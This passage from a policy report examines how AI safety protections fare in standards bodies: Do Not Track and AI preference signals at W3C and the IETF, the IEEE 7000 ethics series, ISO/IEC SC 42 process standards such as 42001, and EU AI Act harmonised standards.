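Opponents could dispute a protection's details or let work go ahead on a version that nobody was required to follow, so they rarely had to argue that the protection itself was wrong.

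| | Do Not Track | EME covenant | AI Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Does tracking mean collecting data or only using it for adverts? | Whose work counts as legitimate? | What counts as training, search or an AI answer? |
| Default | No signal, so tracking continues | No promise, so companies can sue | No stated preference, so companies decide |
| Narrowed scope | Exceptions for security and other purposes | A version covering only leaks of private data | A company-backed signal for training only |
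| Enforcement | None | A legally binding promise | None |

W3C and the IETF each chartered a group to develop a signal that companies could ignore, though neither group had finished a standard by the end of 2026. W3C never took up the covenant, which courts could have enforced against companies. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but an advocate who is offered a working group in exchange for dropping enforcement should ask what else would make companies comply.

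It is hard to tell deliberate stalling from honest disagreement. AIPREF's critics were right that search engines use AI everywhere, and a standard that ignored this could have hidden publishers from their readers. One useful clue is whether objectors offer a version they would implement. Microsoft did so in AIPREF when it suggested basing preferences on what a system shows users. The advertising industry also made an offer on Do Not Track, but it would have left most data collection in place.

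#### The case for a weaker standard

The main defence of these compromises is that a standard protects people only if companies implement it. An IETF document that banned AI training without permission would not stop a company that ignored it, whereas a narrow signal that four of the largest AI companies honour could change how they treat millions of pages. Berners-Lee made a related argument for EME, that studios unable to protect films in browsers might move viewers to apps with weaker privacy. This argument supports publishing EME, but it justifies rejecting the covenant only if the covenant would have driven the studios away, which nobody tested.

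Making concessions does not guarantee adoption. Supporters of Do Not Track accepted exceptions to make the standard easier to implement, but most websites ignored it anyway. A concession is worth making when companies commit to something specific in return, such as a date by which they will comply. Microsoft has given a date for the training signal, which meets that test. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says only "in the coming months", which barely meets it.

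Companies' willingness to comply can also change, although the defence assumes that it is fixed. California changed it with a law and a fine. Browser makers didn't need advertisers' consent, and by 2019 Safari and Firefox were blocking many trackers themselves. Publishers can likewise block crawlers they don't trust, although operators can disguise their crawlers.

Advocates of agent auditing could use the same approach. An airline that wanted to know who had authorised a booking could refuse agents that didn't supply a delegation chain, without waiting for every agent company to agree. It would lose some sales, so it would probably need other airlines to do the same or a regulator to require it.

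## Ethics and transparency standards at the IEEE

At the W3C and the IETF, advocates tried to add protections to technology that companies were already building, and those companies could delay or weaken those protections. The IEEE started separate standards for ethical concerns. People who care about bias or transparency can write their own document without first persuading the engineers who design robots or wireless networks, but those engineers can continue their work without reading it.

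The programme grew out of the IEEE's Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which began in April 2016, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*. The programme's standards are numbered from 7000 upwards, with a "P" prefix until the IEEE approves them. In Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms*, Marie-Jose Montpetit, a senior IEEE member, described a move from standards "strictly related to a technology, process, or device" towards societal concerns.

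Ethics projects follow the IEEE's ordinary rules. A committee that decides to start one has six months to submit its authorisation request, under the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) *Standards Board Operations Manual*. Individuals wrote the early ethics standards, but in some newer AI projects the voting members are companies and other organisations. A company that stayed out of the drafting can still join the ballot and vote against the text, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Development Principles* (2023).

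### The first 14 projects

The projects numbered 7000 to 7013 all began between 2016 and about 2018, so they have had time to finish.

| Number | Subject | Authorised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | About 2016 | Published 2021 |
| 7001 | Transparency | December 2016 | Published March 2022 |
| 7002 | Data privacy | December 2016 | Published April 2022 |
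| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | About 2017 | Published January 2025 |
| P7004 | Child and student data | June 2020, probably a renewal | Open |
| 7005 | Employers' use of staff data | March 2017 | Published November 2021 |
| P7006 | Personal AI agents | March 2017 | Authorisation ran to December 2021, no standard known |
| 7007 | Formal definitions for ethical robotics | May 2017 | Published November 2021 |
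| P7008 | Nudging | June 2017 | Open |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | June 2017 | Published July 2024 |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | About 2017 | Published 2020 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | About 2017 | Open |
| 7012 | Privacy terms that software can read | December 2017 | Published January 2026 |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | About 2017 | Group dissolved December 2019 |

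The IEEE has published nine of the 14 ethics projects, or 64 per cent. With so few projects, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 84 per cent. The rate is within the range of a half to three-quarters for drafts that IETF working groups adopt, so the ethics projects don't look unusually likely to fail.

For the six published standards with exact dates for both authorisation and publication, the median time between the two was 5.3 years. The fastest, 7007 (IEEE SA, 2021), took four and a half years, and the slowest, 7012, took just over eight. Counting all 14 projects, including the unfinished ones, it took about seven years for half of them to reach publication.

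The official dates can also understate how long a standard took. Horizon describes a seven-year process for IEEE 7003, but IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025) gives an authorisation date of September 2023, which would make 7003 the fastest of all at 16 months. The 2023 date is probably a renewal.

All six standards with exact dates took longer than the four years that the IEEE normally allows. Nobody has shown that ethics standards are slower than other IEEE standards, and the IEEE doesn't appear to publish a completion rate or median time for its standards in general. Other projects overrun too. In October 2025 the IEEE's review committee recommended extensions for guides on grounding power lines and investigating transformer failures, according to IEEE SA's *NesCom recommendations* (2025).

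The facial analysis project is the clearest failure. In December 2019 its parent committee discussed the group's leadership and its "potential for progress in the near future", then dissolved the group without objection, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 13 Minutes* (2019). The members wanted work on the subject to continue and planned to build connections with industry, which suggests that too few companies had been involved. The nudging project may also have failed, as it has been open for more than nine years. IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging* would require organisations to show evidence that they had tried to prevent harm from systems that subtly influence people.

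### IEEE 7000: turning values into requirements

The IEEE approved 7000 on 16 June 2021 as a "model process" for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. Suppose a company is designing a camera that alerts care-home staff when a resident falls. Its engineers could apply the process like this:

1. They describe how the camera will work and whom it will affect, including residents, relatives, visitors and night staff.
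2. They ask these people, or others who can speak for them, which values the camera could support or harm. Relatives mention safety, residents mention privacy and dignity, and staff worry about being watched at work.
3. They rank the values with the company's management. In this case, residents' safety comes first, their privacy second and the staff's privacy third.
4. They turn each value into requirements that an engineer can build and test. To protect residents' privacy, the camera must analyse images itself and send only an alert.
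5. They look for ways the design could still harm a value and add controls. If the network fails, for example, the camera must sound an alarm in the room.
6. They keep a record that links each requirement to the value behind it.

The ranking matters when values conflict. Staff might want to see a video clip before they run to a room, because many alerts will be false. With safety ranked above privacy, the company could allow a short clip, but it would have to explain why an outline of the person wouldn't be enough. Someone reviewing the camera later could trace that decision to the ranking.

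A second company could follow the same steps, rank cost savings above privacy, and stream video to a call centre. IEEE 7000 is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, and doesn't prescribe how to rank values. Following it therefore shows that a company considered those values, but not that it made a good choice.

### IEEE 7001: transparency for different audiences

IEEE 7001 comes closer to measuring a product. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described the draft and argued that transparency can be measured and tested. It identified five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, agencies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has five levels of transparency, which IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes as ranging from "minimally acceptable to stringent". A company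 can use the levels to assess an existing system or to set targets for a new one.

For passengers in a driverless taxi, who count as users, the levels in the draft would mean roughly this:

| Level | What a passenger would get |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the taxi behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training that lets them try out situations |
| 3 | An answer when they ask why the taxi has just braked |
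| 4 | An answer when they ask what it would do if a cyclist pulled out |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to what they need to know |

After a crash, an investigator needs a record of what the taxi detected and what it decided to do. A taxi that chats fluently with passengers but keeps no such record could score well for users and badly for investigators. Scoring the taxi separately for each group prevents the company from using the good score to hide the bad one.

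The levels also apply to software with no physical body, such as chatbots and systems that recommend a medical diagnosis, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A language model can give a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer, so a tester would have to check whether the explanation was true as well as whether the user received one.

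### Bias and fail-safe design

IEEE 7003 covers how to choose data for checking a system, the limits within which people should use it, and ways to stop them misreading its results. For example, a bank that had tested a lending model only on salaried workers would have to say so before a branch used it on the self-employed. According to IEEE SA, the main tool is a "Bias Profile", which separates bias that a system needs from bias that harms people. A lending model should favour applicants who can repay, but not applicants of a particular race.

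IEEE 7009 sets out methods for designing systems that fail safely, such as a delivery robot that stops at the kerb when its cameras fail. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace describes the published research that the working group drew on and has released to the public. The group began a follow-on project in November 2024.

The project seems to have become less ambitious. An early scope, reproduced by StandICT.eu, included procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying" how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The summary in IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024) does not mention these procedures, although the standard itself may still contain some tests.

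7005 changed in a similar way. Biometric Update's *IEEE plans development of standards to advance security of employees personal data* quotes an early description that offered methods "to help employers to certify" how they handle staff data. The version that IEEE SA (2021) published excludes certification processes from its scope. The drafters may have decided that certification belonged elsewhere, but an employer can now follow 7005 without a set procedure for checking that it does.

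### Evidence of use

The best evidence of outside interest in IEEE 7000 is that ISO and IEC adopted it as an international standard in November 2022, as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Adoption gave the process a much wider audience, including the national bodies that republish ISO documents, but it doesn't show how many companies use the standard.

The IEEE's announcement of 7000 is weaker evidence. In it, the IEEE recommended the standard to organisations that wanted to reduce risk and strengthen relationships with customers, according to I-Connect007's *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design* (2021). An independent study would have to compare products whose designers used 7000 with similar products whose designers didn't.

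Researchers have paid attention to the series. The paper by Winfield and colleagues has 95 citations, though some may come from people who have never built a system. The people who wrote the standards also wrote some of the literature. Wallace chairs the fail-safe group, and *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* gives its authors' "collective perspective" on an unfinished project. Such work explains the drafters' intentions well but is weak evidence of whether they succeeded.

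Certification could supply better evidence. Assessors for IEEE CertifAIEd, the IEEE's certification scheme for AI ethics, judge products against the scheme's own criteria on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, so a certificate doesn't necessarily mean that a product conforms to 7001 or 7003. Schiff argues that certification can put market pressure on companies even when a standard is voluntary, because a seal reassures customers and investors. He also warns that companies and auditors may both prefer low, simple standards. How many applicants fail, and what they change to pass, would therefore be better evidence than the number of certificates.

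Buyers can also require the standards in contracts. In 2025 the IEEE completed 3119, a standard for buying AI and automated decision systems. A city that used it could write a level from 7001 into a tender, and suppliers would have to meet that level to win the work. The number of tenders that name a 7000-series standard would be a good measure of how far the published standards have become requirements.

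### Are ethics standards easy to publish because they are optional?

A sceptic could say that the IEEE can publish ethics standards because nobody has to follow them, so companies have little reason to oppose them. Companies may even benefit from such standards. Schiff describes "ethics washing", in which a company claims to follow a framework, or the convenient parts of one, while doing little to reduce harm.

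Starting a project is easier than publishing a standard. More than a third of the first 14 projects have produced no standard, and most of the others took over four years. In 2026, the IEEE committee on the social implications of technology had 26 projects of its own in development and only five published standards, according to IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*, though many of the 26 are recent.

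Slow progress on ethics standards doesn't show that companies resisted them, because volunteers also run out of time and terms like "bias" are hard to define. Votes and comments from the ballots would be better evidence, but the IEEE doesn't appear to make them public. Ethics standards also aren't unusual in being voluntary, since the IEEE's Wi-Fi standards are too.

Ethics standards may be easier to finish once they leave out the means of checking compliance. This narrower version of the criticism is more convincing. The changes to IEEE 7005 and 7009 fit this explanation, but IEEE 7001 counts against it because its drafters kept measurable levels.

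Supporters can reply that even an optional standard gives people shared methods and terms. If a hospital asks for a "transparent" care robot, one supplier might offer a manual and another a robot that explains its actions, and both could claim to meet the request. If the hospital instead asks for level 3 transparency for users, it can compare the two offers. A regulator could use the same scale rather than spend five years developing its own.

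This reply works well for 7001 and for 7007, which gives engineers formal definitions of terms. It works less well for 7000, because two companies can follow the same process and produce results that a buyer can't compare. The reply also depends on buyers and regulators using the shared terms.

### AI agents

The IEEE authorised work on personal AI agents early, with IEEE SA's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), but the project apparently ended without a standard. Another early project, 7012, now covers agents as well as websites. Under IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Machine Readable Privacy Terms* (2026), a person's software offers a company a choice of standard privacy contracts, and both sides keep matching records of the one they sign. This goes further than Do Not Track, which only sent a request, but a company can still decline to take part.

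At least six newer projects deal directly with agents.

| Project | Authorised | Purpose | Safety content in the title or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3833 | February 2025 | Framework for proactive agents | Security considerations |
| P3709 | September 2025 | Framework for agentic AI | None |
| P3933 | February 2026 | Capabilities of agents for materials research | None |
| P7022 | March 2026 | Trustworthy generative and agentic AI in business software | Tracing, human checks and escalation |
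| P3945.3 | Mid-2026 | Classifying industrial agents and rating their maturity | None |
| P3794.1 | Mid-2026 | Building collections of agent skills | None |

Only P7022 is mainly about safety. The summary of IEEE SA's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for example, mentions commercial use and technical requirements but no protections. The finished documents could still include protections. But separate ethics projects may make it easier for people writing technical frameworks to assume that someone else is handling safety, as several IETF groups did with accountability.

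IEEE SA's P7022, *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria*, would cover much of what an auditor needs. If a company's finance agent paid an invoice, for example, the company would have to be able to trace the payment back to the instruction behind it. It would also have to be able to refer cases to a person when the agent's confidence was low. Trace logs would count as evidence of compliance.

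However, the project excludes "multi-step autonomous planning controls". An agent could add a fake supplier to the company's records and then pay it, with each step looking routine. P7022's logs might help an investigator reconstruct the fraud, but the standard would not specify controls on how the agent planned those steps. The project is also at an early stage. If it takes the median time for the six dated standards, the IEEE will publish the standard in mid-2031.

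## AI risk standards at ISO and IEC

At ISO and IEC, a safety proposal needs support from several countries before anyone drafts the standard, and it often gets that support. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, has published standards on managing AI risk, assessing harm to people and auditing companies. These standards mostly cover how an organisation should run its processes and almost never set a level of safety that an AI system must reach.

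### How SC 42 chooses its projects

SC 42 first met in April 2018. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 voting countries and six published standards. By September 2025 the committee had 49 voting countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

SC 42 reacts to proposals rather than setting its own agenda, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Ideas come from national bodies, public workshops, partner organisations and the working groups' annual planning. The committee's full meeting, held twice a year, can then agree to ballot the voting countries on a new project under the usual ISO and IEC rules.

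Open disagreement seems unusual at the full meetings of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee passed 34 resolutions in Seoul in April 2024 and another 34 in Versailles that October. *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treat each resolution as unanimous unless noted otherwise. Arguments about content probably happen earlier, in working groups whose documents outsiders can't read.

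An advocate without a national body's support can propose work only through a liaison organisation. ISO lists 26 organisations with the closest grade of liaison status, which lets them propose work. They include Consumers International, the Partnership on AI and the OECD, which already has one project in the programme.

### What the catalogue contains

ISO's list of SC 42's work had 93 entries on 22 June 2026, of which 43 were published documents, 49 were in development and one had been withdrawn. The table leaves out the withdrawn document and counts every part, amendment and new edition separately.

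| Main subject | Published | In development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-oriented | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Borderline | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Other | 26 | 28 | 54 |
| Total | 43 | 49 | 92 |

A document counts as safety-oriented if its title or scope is mainly about risk, safety, bias, ethics, privacy, transparency, human control, incident records or audit. The borderline group includes documents on robustness, reliability and general testing, plus one on environmental effects and one on nudging. Most of the others cover terminology, data quality, big data and ways of describing or measuring AI systems.

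Safety-oriented documents make up 29 per cent of the SC 42 total, or 41 per cent with the borderline group. In the July count of IETF drafts on AI agents, the figure was 14 per cent. The two bodies do such different work that the gap is weak evidence about their attitudes. Few of the 54 other documents at SC 42 would give an AI system a new function, so safety work there does not compete with capability work the way it does at the IETF.

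The list also leaves out proposals that countries voted down, so it can't be used to calculate an adoption rate. It does show that safety is an ordinary subject for SC 42, accounting for about the same share of published documents (30 per cent) as of those in development (29 per cent).

### The main safety documents

| Document | Content | Work agreed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | October 2020 | December 2023 |
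| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | Before October 2020 | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing effects on people and society | April 2022 | May 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for firms that audit against 42001 | Late 2022 | July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report on AI and functional safety | April 2020 | January 2024 |

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records when SC 42 approved these projects or agreed to ballot them. The four with known starting dates took from about two years and eight months to three years and nine months. The fastest of the six IEEE ethics standards with known dates took four and a half years. ISO and IEC cancel projects that run late, which may explain some of the difference.

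To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a retailer whose AI agent decides on refunds would need an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a process for assessing risks and regular internal audits. It would also need to keep improving this management system, according to the scope statement reproduced in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue from the standards seller iTeh.

The retailer could use 23894 to work out what might go wrong. It applies ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. The retailer would identify risks, such as customers lying, analyse how likely and serious they are, decide which ones matter and then treat them. The standard is guidance that an organisation can adapt to its circumstances, so it contains no requirements that the retailer could fail to meet.

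ISO/IEC 42005 covers the effects of AI systems on people, such as customers wrongly denied a refund by a retailer's system. It advises organisations on when to assess these effects, how to do so at each stage of a system's life, and what to record. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firm that audits the retailer. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, so auditors have to understand AI as well as management systems.

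TR 5469 is closer to traditional engineering. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems responding correctly. In a factory with a robot arm, the report would cover three situations:

- A camera with AI stops the arm when it sees a hand.
- AI controls the arm, but a simple light barrier without AI can cut the power.
- Engineers use AI to help design the safety system.

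TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to ballot a successor that would set requirements. The successor became TS 22440, whose three parts contain requirements, guidance and examples. All three were still committee drafts in June 2026. The text also has to pass a joint ballot with the IEC committee responsible for functional safety in industry and with JTC 21, the European AI committee.

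### What an auditor checks

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing the impacts its AI systems could have on individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. The organisation must document the results and consider them when it assesses risks.

For the retailer, an auditor would look for evidence such as:

- a written process that sets out when the retailer makes an assessment and who does it
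- a completed assessment of the refund agent, covering misuse such as false stories about missing parcels
- risk records that take the findings into account
- a new assessment after any major change, such as a switch to a different AI model, which a later clause requires

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require the auditor to test a retailer's AI agent with fraudulent claims. It lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so if the agent pays out on 20 per cent of fraudulent claims, the retailer could record that figure, accept the losses, and pass. The standard's annex of controls includes testing, and the auditor can ask to see the results, but the retailer chooses the tests and the pass mark.

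The audit could also miss an ability that nobody thought to test, or a change that the model's supplier made a week later. The clause still has some force, because a retailer that had never considered fraud, or had kept no record of doing so, would have to fix this to get its certificate.

### Why countries agree on processes

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi examined why bodies like ISO struggle to go further. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people at rival organisations, and people at companies and governments that use the standards. Their case study was fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

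Countries disagree about what counts as fair. Under a US rule of thumb, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. If an AI system shortlists 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, the women's rate is 76 per cent of the men's, which may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. SC 42's report on bias avoids the problem by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy rather than dealing directly with fairness.

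A process standard avoids the dispute. Britain and the United States can both vote to require companies to document how they define fairness, because each country can apply its own law to the definition.

Technology also changes faster than the committee can write standards. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and developers update language models far more often. SC 42's specification on treating unwanted bias appeared in October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT, yet it covers systems that sort things into categories or predict numbers, and is hard to apply to a chatbot that writes text. Interviewees added that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

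Good tests for language models are scarce too. Some of an AI system's important properties may appear only once people start using it, whereas a manufacturer can check a shipping container against a standard's dimensions and performance requirements before it leaves the factory. If a committee set a pass mark today, the test might no longer measure anything useful by the time the standard was published.

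Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and write fairly general standards for them. More agile organisations would produce the detailed technical specifications. The obvious candidates are the government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems.

Roberts and Ziosi considered letting new organisations replace ISO, as the IETF did for internet standards. They rejected this because the need to connect pushed companies to adopt internet standards but doesn't push them to adopt safety standards, while ISO has ties to governments and certifiers who can. Roberts and Ziosi also doubted that ISO's fast-track procedures would help much. These are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own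 text through.

The researchers' evidence is strongest on how standards committees work. They don't present fairness as a representative case, and it may be an unusually hard one. Governments probably disagree less about whether a chatbot should help someone make a biological weapon than about who should be shortlisted for a job. But they could agree on the danger and still accept different amounts of risk. For this reason, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* considers safety thresholds for the most advanced models better suited to a group of like-minded countries than to SC 42's whole membership.

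### Proposals for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create a biological weapon, and set thresholds at which the company must add protections. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894.

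The standards were more systematic than the companies' frameworks. They call for organisations to justify their criteria for acceptable risk and to give risk management enough resources, which most of the companies left vague. The frameworks were more specific about frontier AI. Some provided for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor 23894 explicitly addresses, and for testing by outsiders, which risk management standards rarely cover.

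SC 42 has started to fill some of these gaps, though no project on its June 2026 list was devoted to frontier models.

| Subject | Nearest project | Proposer | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | TS 42119-7, on red teaming | Unclear | Early drafting |
| Tests of generative AI | TS 42119-8 | Singapore | Early drafting |
| Incident reporting | 25870 | Probably the OECD | Early drafting |
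| Risks of generative AI | TS 25568 | Unclear | Committee draft |
| Logging by AI systems | 24970 | Unclear | Final draft |
| Human oversight | 42105 | Unclear | Final draft |
| Control of AI agents | None | None | Possible future topic |

#### Testing and incidents

A determined country can get a subject onto the programme quickly, as Singapore did with generative AI testing. In the September 2025 business plan, the number 42119-8 belonged to a document on systems that keep learning, which the working group didn't expect to work on for at least five years. Singapore then proposed a standard for testing generative AI, which the committee considered at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). By June, Singapore's proposal was an approved project with the number 42119-8.

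w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on Singapore's existing toolkits for testing AI. MLCommons is contributing its experience in designing performance and safety tests. This is close to the partnership that Roberts and Ziosi recommended, although here the outside specialists are helping to write the ISO document itself.

MLCommons says the project is about what makes a test useful. It covers safety evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A developer could probably follow such a standard and still release a model that did badly on the tests. Neither this project's title nor that of the separate red teaming project mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other dangerous capability.

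The incident project would define the data that a report on an AI failure should contain. ISO/IEC JTC 1 says that SC 42 accepted a project proposed by the OECD but does not name it. Incident reporting is the most likely candidate among the new subjects. If a retailer's AI refund agent paid thousands of false claims, a common format would let a regulator compare the case with failures elsewhere. The requirement for the retailer to file the report would have to come from outside the standard.

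#### Agents and frontier risk

SC 42's plans for agents are modest. In the 2025 business plan, one working group intended to look at data management for agents within 12 months, and another hoped to identify projects on agents and human-machine teams within three years. A third put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, five or more years away.

Meanwhile, other standards groups have started work on agents. In *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, notified SC 42 in December 2025 of new work on trust frameworks for agents. ISO's blockchain committee was voting on a governance framework for trustworthy agents in August 2026, according to ISO (2026). An advocate for agent safety may therefore find a more willing committee outside SC 42, but risks ending up with several incompatible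 standards.

The most direct proposal on frontier risk is a US national project under INCITS, an American standards developer. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people in June to help write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, including new cybersecurity and biological threats. Neither ISO nor IEC has adopted the project, but the United States could later offer the finished text to SC 42.

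The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, supports the project. It had told the US government's standards agency in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that testing under frontier frameworks differs significantly from testing for other AI. The developers know these tests best, but they also have an interest in a standard that endorses the thresholds they have chosen.

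The Forum isn't among SC 42's liaison organisations, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from traditional standards bodies. Without those companies, SC 42 would find it hard to write detailed tests for frontier models. Its parent committee, JTC 1, doesn't seem to be pressing it to write them. The main outcomes JTC 1 reported from its May 2026 meeting concerned subjects such as the metaverse, 3D printing and brain-inspired computing hardware (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). It did launch a survey on future work, open to national bodies until August.

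### Whether process standards can be tightened

A critic could call these documents safety in name only. A company can hold a 42001 certificate while its model fails every outside safety test. Of the 13 safety-oriented documents that SC 42 has published, only 42001 and 42006 have scope statements that mention requirements. The other 11 offer guidance, descriptions or definitions. The projects in development look similar, since seven of the 14 have "guidance" in their titles and only one has "requirements".

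Supporters can answer that process standards create duties that a committee can make stricter later. Once a retailer has to keep an impact assessment, a regulator can demand it and a court can read it. If trained auditors already visit every year, SC 42 could add a test to their list without first building an inspection system. Potter (2025) argues in *Watching the Shift*, a commentary on the committee's October 2025 meeting, that SC 42's work now underpins frameworks that other technical committees have to take into account. If so, a stricter clause could affect far more than the companies that hold certificates.

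Functional safety is the best evidence for this view. SC 42 began with a report describing methods, then moved to a specification with requirements, and may later turn that into a full International Standard. There are also signs of a shift from auditing companies to assessing their products. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741 Information technology*, a notice from Britain's national standards body, describes a proposed framework for setting out an AI system's boundaries, purpose and context so that an assessor can evaluate the system itself.

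The work on functional safety began in 2020 and still hadn't produced a published requirement by mid-2026, even though engineers could build on long-established rules for industrial machinery. Frontier AI developers have no comparable body of practice. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 would be due for review around the end of 2028, although SC 42 could start sooner. Companies that were already certified would then have a reason to oppose any change that might make them lose their certification.

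The supporters' argument is therefore plausible but mostly untested. A modest addition to 42001 would test it without requiring countries to agree on values. SC 42 could let each company keep its own threshold for acceptable risk, but require it to publish the threshold and have an independent tester check whether its system complies. The retailer could still tolerate a 20 per cent failure rate on fraudulent claims, but its customers, insurers and regulators would know that it does.

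## European law and the standards written for it

SC 42 writes a standard when enough countries want one, whereas European Union lawmakers chose the subjects first and then asked standards bodies to write the standards. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. It requires these systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, for example, but leaves most technical details to standards. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985.

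### From the Act to a standard

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A standard for it goes through these steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries. It first did so in May 2023 and issued a new version in 2025, after the Act had passed.
2. A working group in JTC 21, their joint AI committee, writes a draft. Commission officials give legal advice.
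3. National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft in a public enquiry.
4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, Formal Vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and their members adopt it unaltered as a national standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

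Citation gives the company a "presumption of conformity". If its software follows the standard, authorities must presume that the software meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The company may show compliance in another way, but then has to build its own case. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

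The 2025 request covers only high-risk systems. An AI agent that shortlists job candidates would need to meet the requirements for those systems, but one that books flights probably wouldn't. Article 40 also allows standards for general-purpose AI models, but the request doesn't cover them.

### Progress on the ten subjects

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists JTC 21's main projects as of July 2026. National standards bodies, including Serbia's (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and Germany's (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), give later dates for some drafts.

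| Subject | Article | Main document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development in July 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry closed in July 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed in October 2026 |
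| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, on computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | No separate project on Luxembourg's list | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Public draft dated July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

EN 18286 is the only finished standard on the list. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life.

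EN 18286 is a process standard. The company selling the ranking software could use it to show that it has the management system Article 17 requires, but not that the software ranks people accurately. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards says requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 had to depart from this because Article 17 regulates how a company is run. The standards that deal more directly with the product are still drafts.

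### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

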